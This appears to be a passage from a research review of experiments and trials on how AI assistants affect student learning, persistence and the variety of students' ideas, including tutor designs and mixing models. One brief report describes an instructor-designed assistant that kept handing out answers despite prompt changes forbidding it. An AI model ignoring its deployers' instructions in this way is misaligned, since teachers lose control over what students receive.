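Another set of experiments tested whether people keep trying after they lose access to an assistant. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 adults in the US to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, it already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

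| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could reach three by copying its answers. As a result, they dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. When they used a pretest without AI instead, the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

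The six-point gap could reflect less practice rather than a loss of skills people already had. Those without the assistant had just practised on 11 similar problems, while many of those with it had practised very little. In the pretest experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. People chose how to use it, so the comparison isn't a fair test of hints. But the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation.

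The skipping is harder to interpret. The researchers paid everybody the same whatever they solved, so skipping saved effort without reducing anyone's pay. In the reading experiment, they also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Students whose marks are at stake would probably persist for longer. Still, Grace Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who see an assistant finish a task in seconds may come to expect such tasks to be quick, and then find working alone more tiresome than before. The experiments tested people immediately after the assistant was removed, so the effect might be irritation that passes within the hour, or it might build up over a year of daily use.

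Confidence can fall without any loss of skill. *When AI Sparks Less* (Endres, Schöttl and Baisch, 2026) reports an experiment with 82 people in which those who used generative AI for a creative task found the task less motivating and rated their own skills lower, although they judged their performance no differently. By contrast, the Middlebury students who were allowed AI enjoyed their task 11% more and felt no less capable.

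Students' beliefs about AI could also make them reluctant to work alone. After the second Middlebury test, which students took without AI, Contractor and Reyes asked them how much access to AI in the first session had changed, or would have changed, their scores. Students who had been allowed AI estimated a gain of 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured effect of 3.9. Those who hadn't thought they would have gained 25.5 points. A student who overestimates the assistant that much may see little point in attempting an assignment without it, even if her own work is good.

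### Compared with a search engine

In most of these experiments, the people without AI had no outside help, but a student without an assistant would normally look things up. If Sourati and colleagues are right that people absorb and adapt what they take from older sources, students who learned by searching the web should do better on an unassisted test than students who learned from a chatbot.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study led by Nataliya Kosmyna at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known comparison of writing with and without a chatbot. Participants wrote essays on broad questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, using a chatbot, Google Search or no tool. According to The New Yorker (2025), the chatbot users' essays tended to converge on the same words and ideas. Some chatbot users felt no ownership of their essays, and in one round of testing 80% of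 them couldn't quote from what they had submitted.

These results are weaker evidence of lasting harm than the phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt" in the study's subtitle might suggest. People can't be expected to quote sentences that a chatbot wrote for them, and failing to do so doesn't show that they would now write worse alone. The similar essays were also written with the tool, so they don't show how alike the same people's ideas would be without it. Grace Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples.

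The comparison at Middlebury was different because students who weren't allowed AI could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library. AI didn't make the essays more alike, probably because all the students shared the same introductory reading. Essays written without AI already resembled that reading (a similarity of 0.81) slightly more than they resembled each other, and AI hardly changed this. The SAT questions ask for general opinions, so a chatbot may have been the main thing many writers had in common. In a course with a set text, the whole class has already read the same material, so a chatbot is only one of the influences they share.

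Two trials that compared AI assistants with web search suggest opposite effects on skill. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in January 2026, programmers completed two tasks with a code library called Trio and then took a quiz on the concepts they had used. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one group had an assistant based on GPT-4o and the other had only documentation and web search. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, and the assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

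The largest difference was on questions about debugging, which test whether a programmer can see that code is wrong and why. A programmer who can't recognise faulty code can't check what the assistant writes, and so has to rely on it more the next time.

By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight after the session than students who had only the older sources, who averaged 56.3%. Some of this gain came from cheating, because students in the AI group more often broke the rule against outside help during the test. Leaving out those who admitted it reduced the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, though this wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

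How much students retain may depend more on how they use a source than on what kind of source it is. Contractor and Reyes read the conversation logs and sorted the AI users by whether they had worked with the assistant or had it do the work. Those who had it do the work handed in essays rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later their unassisted essays were rated 0.14 below. Only 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven students, fell into this group, and they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with. Still, the pattern matches the fraction experiments, in which people who asked for answers did worst.

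What learners already know could also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. First-year students are closer to the juniors, so they might not benefit either. But Contractor and Reyes also cite a study by Cruces and colleagues in which adults with less education kept some of what they had gained from AI.

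The incentive to hurry also differed between the trials. The programmers had to finish as quickly as possible. The Middlebury students gained nothing by finishing early, because they had to stay for at least the first 50 minutes of the session. They spent about 33 minutes on the topic with or without AI, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes point to a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the students who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the fall in exam scores associated with AI. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI scored just as well. Ordinary homework is more like the programming task than the Middlebury session, because students can stop as soon as they have something to hand in.

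## Whether different models, roles or personas restore variety

A university that worries about sameness could keep AI assistance and give different students different models, give every student several models, have one model play several roles, or make one model produce more varied answers. Only the first option guarantees that some classmates get their help from different sources. With the others, the whole class could still share the same models or roles.

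### The arithmetic of a mixed class

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a large class divides equally among K models, so two randomly chosen students have the same model with probability 1/K. Let W be the average similarity of texts by two students who used the same model, and B the average for two students who used different ones. The expected similarity across the class is:

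(1/K) × W + (1 − 1/K) × B = B + (W − B)/K

Suppose similarity would be 0.70 without AI, W is 0.80 and B is 0.76. A single shared model then raises similarity by 0.10, and the table shows how much of that rise a mixture would remove.

| Number of models | Expected similarity | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.764 | 36% |
| No limit | 0.76 | 40% |

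The second model helps more than any later one, and adding more models never brings the class below 0.76. The result depends most on how different the models are. If B were 0.72, two models would remove 40% of the rise, as much as an unlimited number removes in the table.

When students choose their own model, the mixture is usually less even. If 80% choose ChatGPT and two other models get 10% each, two students picked at random use the same model 66% of the time, and similarity falls only to 0.786. To get the full benefit of three models, a university would have to assign them evenly.

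### How different the models are

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared the variety of chatbots' answers with that of people's answers. They gave three creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The first task was to list creative uses for objects such as a fork, the second was to write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before, and the third was to name ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, they kept only seven chatbots, each from a different developer. The table shows the average distance between answers, where a higher number means more variety.

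| Test | Seven chatbots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On all three tests, chatbots from different companies gave more similar answers than different people did. Some of the gap on the first test came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the gap halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. They published a later version of the study in PNAS Nexus as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

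These results concern B, the similarity between different models. They suggest that even a class using many models would fall well short of human variety if students handed in the answers unchanged. They don't show how much more variety a mixture would give than one model, because the comparison leaves out repeated answers from the same chatbot. Wenger and Kenett compared five versions of Meta's Llama with the unrelated chatbots and found almost the same average distance (0.441 and 0.445). Using models from several companies may therefore add little variety compared with using several versions of one company's model, although the test was too weak to rule out a modest difference.

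In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended requests. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between two answers from the same model (W) and 0.176 between answers from different models (B). By the formula above, answers drawn equally from two models would have about 37% more variance than answers from one, and answers drawn from an unlimited number of models would have 74% more than answers from one.

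The effect on students' essays would be smaller, because students also contribute ideas of their own. In the earlier illustration, where each essay was half the student's idea and half the assistant's, one assistant reduced the variance from 1 to 0.30. Making its suggestions 37% more varied would raise this to 0.32, and making them 74% more varied would raise it to 0.34. Mixing models would matter most for students who hand in the assistant's answer nearly unchanged.

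Embeddings may also misrepresent how answers differ. Ziliang Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings agreed better with a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence (a correlation of 0.61) than with one that uses a single embedding for each whole answer (0.42). On the sentence measure, answers from different models were only 22% further apart than answers from the same model, so splitting a class evenly between two models would increase the average distance between answers by about 11%. The models differed far more in how they opened and closed their answers and in whether they used headings. A teacher whose class used two models might therefore notice two different styles and overlook that the essays make much the same points.

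It isn't clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models were asked for unusual uses of objects, the average distance between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 requests from real users, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Ziliang Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distance between models from five developers fell by 10% between 2024 and 2026, but the distance on their sentence measure rose by 9.6%. Perhaps newer models choose more similar themes but make different points about them.

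Meanwhile, each model's answers to the same request became more alike on most of the measures that changed. If this continues, a class that uses one model will become more uniform, and mixing models will reduce sameness more than it does now. However, the 18 models included small, cheap versions of GPT and Gemini, and the larger models that universities license may behave differently.

### Different models, same mistakes

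Mixing models could also protect a class from a shared mistake, but only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

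Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we should expect more agreement on mistakes than random choice would produce. People share mistakes too, like the medical trainees who misjudged the same scans. Without human answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether the models agree on mistakes more than students would.

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. After allowing for other differences, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A university that picks the most accurate models available may therefore get less protection against shared mistakes than it expects.

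*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

For a class, that last figure is more encouraging than the vote. If half the students use a model that gets a question right and half use one that gets it wrong, they will notice that they disagree. They can then compare reasons or look up the law instead of just counting answers. But when both models make the same mistake, students may take the agreement between two companies' products as confirmation.

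### Two assistants for every student

If every student has two models and follows one of them at random, the result is the same as giving each model to half the class. If every student blends the two equally, the suggestions can become less varied than those of a single model. Suppose each model's suggestions have a variance of 0.2 and the two models' errors and quirks are unrelated. The average of one suggestion from each has a variance of 0.1, because averaging mixes unusual suggestions from one model with ordinary ones from the other. In the half-and-half illustration, this would reduce the variance of the essays from 0.30 to 0.275. However, a student who sees two models disagree may rely less on both.

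The best evidence on this remedy is a writing experiment by Kumar and colleagues. They recruited 419 people online, 247 of whom passed the checks and wrote two usable essays, one argumentative and one creative, with about five minutes for each. Some participants wrote alone. Others had one general assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), which gave feedback of up to 50 words at a time. The rest had both models in different roles. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. For creative essays, one focused on imagination and the other on structure. The researchers assigned the roles to the models at random.

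A language model then extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar these points were within each group.

| | Alone | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in quality over writing alone (five-point scale) | n/a | 0.33 | 0.23 |

People who used one assistant produced more similar ideas than people who wrote alone (p = 0.033), while people who used two produced ideas about as varied as those of people who wrote alone (p = 0.950). Kumar and colleagues conclude that using two assistants preserved variety. But the difference between one assistant and two wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065), and the difference between one and none wouldn't be either after correcting for three comparisons. The effect is also small, since the rise in similarity from 0.735 to 0.748 corresponds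 to about 5% less variance.

In the group with one assistant, some people used Claude and others used ChatGPT. By the mixing formula, similarity would probably have been somewhat higher than 0.748 if they had all used the same model. The experiment may therefore underestimate the effect of licensing a single model, and it did not test whether mixing models across people helps.

Using the pair also changed three things at once: the number of assistants, the models available to each person, and the roles. One model playing both roles, or two general assistants without roles, might have worked just as well. It is also unclear why variety increased, because everyone in this group had the same two models and the same two roles. People may have followed different parts of the advice, or they may have followed less of it, since they found the pair less helpful than a single assistant and more often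 felt overwhelmed or confused. One described the suggestions as "a bit distracting". If two assistants preserve variety mainly because they are harder to use, a school could get the same result more cheaply by offering less help.

The quality scores are inconclusive on this point. The gain was smaller with two assistants, as expected if people used less of the advice, but the difference between 0.33 and 0.23 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 also did the grading, although its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a sample of 83 essays.

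### One model in several roles

Kumar and colleagues also ran a mathematics experiment in which one model, GPT-5.2, played up to three characters. Bob was a tutor who gave hints and feedback. Alice and Charlie were fellow students who made mistakes, Alice in arithmetic and Charlie in concepts. Participants knew about these weaknesses in advance. They answered two problems, such as finding the average speed of a round trip, and had a five-minute lesson with their assigned characters after each one. Participants without AI skipped the lessons. Everyone then played Tetris for a minute before answering new versions of the two problems without help.

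People with no AI got about 42% right, those with only the two peers 48%, those with only the tutor 59% and those with all three characters 65%. The tutor made a significant difference, but adding the peers to the tutor did not (p = 0.307), and neither did the peers on their own. Only 315 of the 614 people recruited passed the checks, about half as many as the researchers had planned for, so the peers may have a benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

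Even the tutor's advantage is hard to attribute to AI alone. The people without AI had no lesson, so those with a tutor spent ten more minutes on the material. A worked solution on paper might have helped as well. The reported statistics also seem to have been calculated as if each person's two answers were independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

The experiment measured correct answers, so it can't show whether people used more varied methods. Peers who make known mistakes might encourage students to check what an assistant tells them, which would help with the shared errors discussed earlier. But if all the students meet the same Alice and Charlie, they could all learn to look for the same two kinds of mistake. As in the writing experiment, people who worked with these characters generally reported more confusion than people who worked alone.

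### A different persona for each student

Roles can make a class more varied if different students get different ones. A university could do this cheaply by keeping one model and adding a different hidden instruction to each student's account. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman tested a version of this by extending Doshi and Hauser's story experiment.

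Wan and Kalman had a model invent ten personas with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots as each persona, all about adventures on another planet. On a scale where 100 means identical, two plots by the same persona had an average similarity of 87.4, and two plots by different personas averaged 82.9. For comparison, they also ran Doshi and Hauser's original prompt 30 times and got plots with a similarity of 91.0.

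The average similarity across all 300 persona plots was about 83.4, so the personas seem to have reduced it by 7.6 points. Plots by a single persona were already 3.6 points less alike than those from the plain prompt, so mixing personas accounts for only about 4 points of the drop. The other 3.6 points could be due to other differences between the setups. GPT-4 answered the plain prompt one plot at a time, while GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots in one long list. A model can avoid repeating earlier plots when they are in its context, as it does with states when someone asks for a list of US states.

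The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose characters bounced through air-filled streets. The least distinctive was Elena, an entrepreneurial North American. Wan and Kalman suggest that her background is closer to what is most common in the model's training data. If so, personas would have to be fairly unusual to add much variety, and unusual personas may not suit many assignments, such as an essay on acid rain.

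In the second part of the study, 97 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, and others could ask for one plot or up to five, drawn at random from the 300. Stories by people who could get one plot were 1.1 points less alike than stories by people who wrote alone (p = 0.019). For people who could get up to five, the difference was half a point and not significant. When the researchers used a simpler test with one average per story, the three groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.103).

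There is weak evidence that persona plots made stories more varied than unaided ones, and somewhat better evidence that they avoided the usual convergence. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, access to one ordinary AI idea made stories 0.87 points more alike, while in Wan and Kalman's, access to one persona plot made them 0.49 points less alike on the same measure. Judging by the standard errors, chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap. However, the experiments had different participants, and Wan and Kalman included no group with ordinary plots. A new experiment would need both kinds of plot, and ratings of the stories, to show whether personas keep the variety without losing the gain in quality.

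Personas don't necessarily make a model's answers more varied for any one student. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared ways of making models answer 193 survey questions as members of different groups. The model gave the same response every time to 10 questions when it had no persona, 17 when it answered as a liberal, and 7 when it answered as a man. A university that assigned personas by students' backgrounds would also risk giving each student a stereotype of their group and making students within each group more alike.

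### Making one model sample more widely

Raising the temperature, which seems the simplest remedy, also makes nonsense more likely. Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett got nonsensical sentences when they tried to force more random text from their chatbots. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They examined the probabilities that 14 models assigned to possible next tokens, and used another model to judge whether each token could lead to a sensible text. A few sensible tokens had most of the probability. The other sensible tokens were scattered far down the list among tokens that led to nonsense, so a higher temperature made both kinds more likely.

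A cutoff strict enough to keep nonsense out of the list of possible next tokens also removes many good alternatives. These losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the good texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly better at ranking sensible tokens above the rest.

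Min-p, the sampling method that helped only a little in Jiang and colleagues' study, uses a cutoff of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected show no advantage for it in variety or quality.

Changing the instructions works better, but only partly. When Wenger and Kenett told the chatbots to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance between the uses they suggested for an object rose from 0.459 to 0.576. That closed about 40% of the gap between the chatbots and people. Telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492, so any unusual instruction may produce part of the gain. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that models from different providers still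 kept to a shared range of ideas, mostly about digital technology.

Bolder instructions can also make answers harder to use. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor in the ordinary way, their labelling model couldn't identify a core idea in 20% of the answers. That figure rose to 39–45% with the rewordings that cut the share of the most common idea furthest. Some of these metaphors may have been too rich for a single label, and others may have been muddled. The researchers didn't test whether quality suffered, which a teacher would want to know before adding such an instruction to every student's assistant.

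Asking for many answers at once avoids some of these problems. One method, verbalized sampling, has the model list several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may not be needed, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all possible answers worked about as well or better. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked only for answers and 87% when also asked for probabilities.

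With only one answer, coverage was 6% either way. Long lists therefore won't make a class more varied if every student takes the first item or the one that looks best. Even with a single licence, a teacher could have the assistant produce one long list, remove the repeats and give each student a different item to develop. Some students would get weaker ideas than others, and all the ideas would still come from one model's range.

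## Whether an assistant designed for teaching would help

Giving students different models or personas doesn't distinguish harmful sameness from the kind teachers spend much of their time trying to produce, which isn't limited to questions with one right answer. After a year of history, students should all check who wrote a source and when, and support their claims with evidence. The class also loses nothing if essays become more alike because everyone has stopped getting the dates wrong.

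Students who agree on the facts don't need to share a thesis, examples, voice or judgement. Two students can agree on what happened in Paris in 1789 but disagree about whether bread prices or new political ideas mattered more, and choose different evidence to argue it. Method falls somewhere in between, because every student needs a sound one but they don't all need the same one. Students can solve a quadratic equation by factorising, completing the square or using the quadratic formula, and a class that knows all three can check one against another.

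If students' work becomes more similar, the assistant may be doing what the school wants. Ideally, an assistant designed for teaching would help students get more answers right and use sounder methods, while letting them decide what to argue and how to write.

### What a tutor does differently

If Ana asks a plain chatbot for help with her essay on school uniforms, it can write the essay for her. Developers can instead have the assistant give hints before answers, ask for her own attempt before it helps, reply with questions, or comment only on a draft she has written. Most tutor designs combine several of these.

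All four should reduce how much of the assistant's material ends up in her essay, and this can matter more than how many models a class uses. In the earlier illustration, a shared assistant that supplied half of each essay cut the class's variance from 1 to 0.30, and mixing models raised it to 0.34 at most. If hints reduced the assistant's share to a fifth, the variance would be 0.65 with a single model. The figure of a fifth is invented because nobody has measured the share for a tutor.

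Another advantage of comments on a draft is that they can respond to what each student has already written. The effect of questions is less predictable. If the assistant asks all thirty students what someone who disagrees with them would say, they may come up with thirty different objections. But asking them all whether they have considered the cost of uniforms gives them the same topic, much as autocomplete gave topics to the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed.

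### Ways around the tutor

Guided Learning, Google's tutor design in its Gemini app, asks questions and breaks problems into steps. For a trial in Sierra Leone, researchers set up students' accounts so that only this feature worked, according to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The restriction implies that students can normally leave the feature. A school that uses a guided mode without such a restriction depends on students to keep choosing it even though it is slower.

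Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, withholds answers by design. Chalkbeat reports that students in a Tennessee trial largely ignored it, asked it off-topic questions or tried to talk it into giving the answer. At the University of Maryland, instructors chose whether the university's assistant would answer directly or guide students towards the answer in tutor mode. Direct answers were the default, and only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*).

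An assistant doesn't always follow its instructions. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, one professor changed the prompt several times, but the assistant "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions", which are the questions where a teacher most needs students to disagree.

Even if an AI tutor refuses to write an essay however often a student asks, the student can still get one from a commercial chatbot. Most Estonian students were already using these chatbots for schoolwork before their schools offered them a guided app.

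### Plain chatbot, tutor or no AI

The best-known test of a tutor design took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly a thousand mathematics students, who came from about fifty classes in the ninth to eleventh grades, according to PsyPost. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students worked through practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT-4 in an interface like ChatGPT's. A second group had GPT-4 with instructions, written with input from teachers, that were meant to protect learning. A third group had no AI. The students then took an exam without any help.

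| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely gone |

These are percentage changes relative to the grades of students without AI, not percentage points. If students without AI had averaged 30 out of 100 in practice, those with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 44 and those with the tutor about 68. If students without AI had also averaged 30 on the exam, those who had practiced with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 25.

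Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The result is strong evidence that the same model can do more or less harm depending on its instructions. It is weaker evidence that tutors help, because students did far better in practice with the tutor but made no comparable gain on the exam. Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor had both teachers' input and limits on what it gave away, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these protected the students.

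A teacher can also learn little about who understands the material from practice grades that have more than doubled, and students may be no better at judging their own understanding. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

### Three trials in 2026

Three larger trials published in 2026 had very different results.

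| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Students below grade level in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Randomly assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| How students met the AI | Teacher-led lessons, in pairs | One click away during required practice | Optional, on the course website |
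| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | The typical student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at least once |
| Main result | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations | Maths scores up 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

Google tested Guided Learning in Sierra Leone with Fab AI, an organisation that promotes educational technology in poorer countries. Teachers used it in half of their weekly maths lessons. They introduced the topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. About three-quarters of Gemini's messages contained a question to help students take the next step, and only 2% gave a solution outright. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used it.

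The gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, and Gemini may not have caused all of it. Students who used Gemini also spent half of their lessons working in pairs and then discussing the material, which might have helped even if they had used a good worksheet instead. Google and Fab AI describe the whole arrangement, including the teachers' planning, as the intervention.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in daily remedial maths sessions. They found gains of about the size they would expect from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but students wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan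 Academy made the tutor open automatically, but this did not detectably change how much students wrote.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the company's founder, Khan, prefers a larger figure of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. This effect still can't be credited to the AI tutor, because the comparison students had a different mix of teaching and software.

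The Maryland trial, led by Jing Liu, gave the most worrying result. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports that, among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. A later version by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, puts the fall in grades across all courses at 0.29 standard deviations, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

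These effects are hard to explain by students' use of the assistant. If only 15% of students used it and it affected nobody else, the users' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. (This assumes that use was about as common in the same-course sections as in the whole trial.) Bartanen, an education professor, argues that a trial with so little use should have found almost no effect. Access might have changed how instructors taught, or how students behaved even if they never opened the assistant. Because there were so few instructors, those in the two groups may also have happened to teach and grade differently.

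The trial also provides little evidence about tutor designs, because the assistant mostly ran in its direct-answer mode. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Maryland's provost said the study had no clear findings, and the university is holding off on a wider release (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

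Together, the trials suggest that whether students use a tutor depends heavily on whether teachers build lessons around it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another of Jing Liu's studies, in which teachers in Arizona assigned problems on a website with an AI tutor. Half of the 6,000 middle-school students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a later maths test than similar students who used the website less. More motivated students may have practised more, so this isn't good evidence that the tutor taught them anything.

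The trial at 19 universities went furthest in tailoring assistants to teaching, by letting each instructor design one. The designs ranged from coaches that asked questions to simulated business clients that students had to interview. On exams without AI, classes that had these assistants scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than classes still waiting for theirs. The trial was too small to show which designs worked. Most of the classes taught statistics, data analysis or similar subjects, so results in essay courses might be quite different.

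### Better scores, but how alike?

None of these trials lists the variety of students' work among its main outcomes. Research on homogenization does compare texts and ideas, but it rarely tests an assistant designed for teaching. For example, Qinghan Liu's team (no connection with the Maryland trial) looked for lasting similarity after students had used an assistant for five days, but that assistant was ordinary ChatGPT. A university can therefore find decent evidence on whether a guided assistant improves exam scores, but none on whether a class using one still produces as many different ideas.

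Test scores offer some indirect evidence about variety. In Sierra Leone, students who began with stronger maths skills gained more from Guided Learning. On the reported estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a student who started one below gained about 0.06. Students' maths skills therefore became less alike, even though their teachers presumably wanted the gap to narrow. In the rewriting experiments, by contrast, the weakest essays improved most, although those students hadn't learned anything.

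At the same time, the students may have become more alike in how they approached a problem. Teachers learned to prepare opening prompts for students to type into Gemini and to write the beginnings of questions on the board, so pairs in the same class would often have started with nearly the same request, like the college students who pasted in only their essay assignment. Khanmigo's suggested prompts could have a similar effect. Both kinds of help make a tutor easier to use, which the Tennessee students clearly needed, but they also remove some of the differences between students' conversations.

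Researchers could learn more from existing material. The Sierra Leone team recorded 7,421 conversations, so it could compare how pairs in the same lesson reached an answer. Students shared devices, so the team couldn't link conversations to individual test scores, but this comparison doesn't require that. The exams from the 19-university trial may be even more useful. The trial randomly assigned classes to get an assistant or wait for one, and students mostly wrote the exams by hand, under supervision and without AI. If instructors kept the papers, researchers could count how many different methods each class used. That would come closer than anything so far to showing whether a class that shares a tutor also comes to reason alike.

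### Thinking first, then asking

Students may learn less if they have to think before opening the assistant, although this seems an obvious way to protect variety. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment in which some students could use an AI tutor throughout a study session, while others had to study alone first. Those with continuous access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the test. They consulted the tutor when they got stuck and built up their understanding in small steps.

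That experiment measured what students learned from set material, not how varied their ideas were. The closest evidence on variety is Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment. When participants started with their own ideas, the ideas stayed varied, but the explanations that the assistant helped to add did not.

The two results are compatible because they concern different stages of an assignment. A student gains little from spending twenty minutes stuck on why bread prices rose in 1789, and thirty different misunderstandings don't help the class. Once she knows the facts, she should decide for herself how much bread prices mattered. A teacher could allow the tutor while students read, have them write a thesis without it, and then allow it again for comments on the draft. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence.

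I also know of no experiment that compares an assistant that only asks questions with one that makes suggestions, and measures how alike the results are. Some studies come close. The single assistant that Kumar and colleagues tested gave only short feedback, yet people's ideas still became slightly more alike. The light users in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues kept their variety, but they had chosen to use AI that way. So feedback can reduce variety, though probably much less than finished text does.

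A direct test would be fairly simple. Four groups of students on the same course would write about the same open question. Three groups would use the same model, with the first getting arguments from it, the second only questions, and the third comments on their drafts. The fourth group would write alone. If the questions made students' arguments more alike, researchers could check whether those students had all answered the same few questions.

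### Could a tutor standardize reasoning more than a chatbot?

An AI tutor that leads every student through the same steps could make a class reason more alike than copying finished answers would. A copied answer affects one assignment, and the student may forget it by the next day. With a tutor, she may remember the steps because she carried them out herself.

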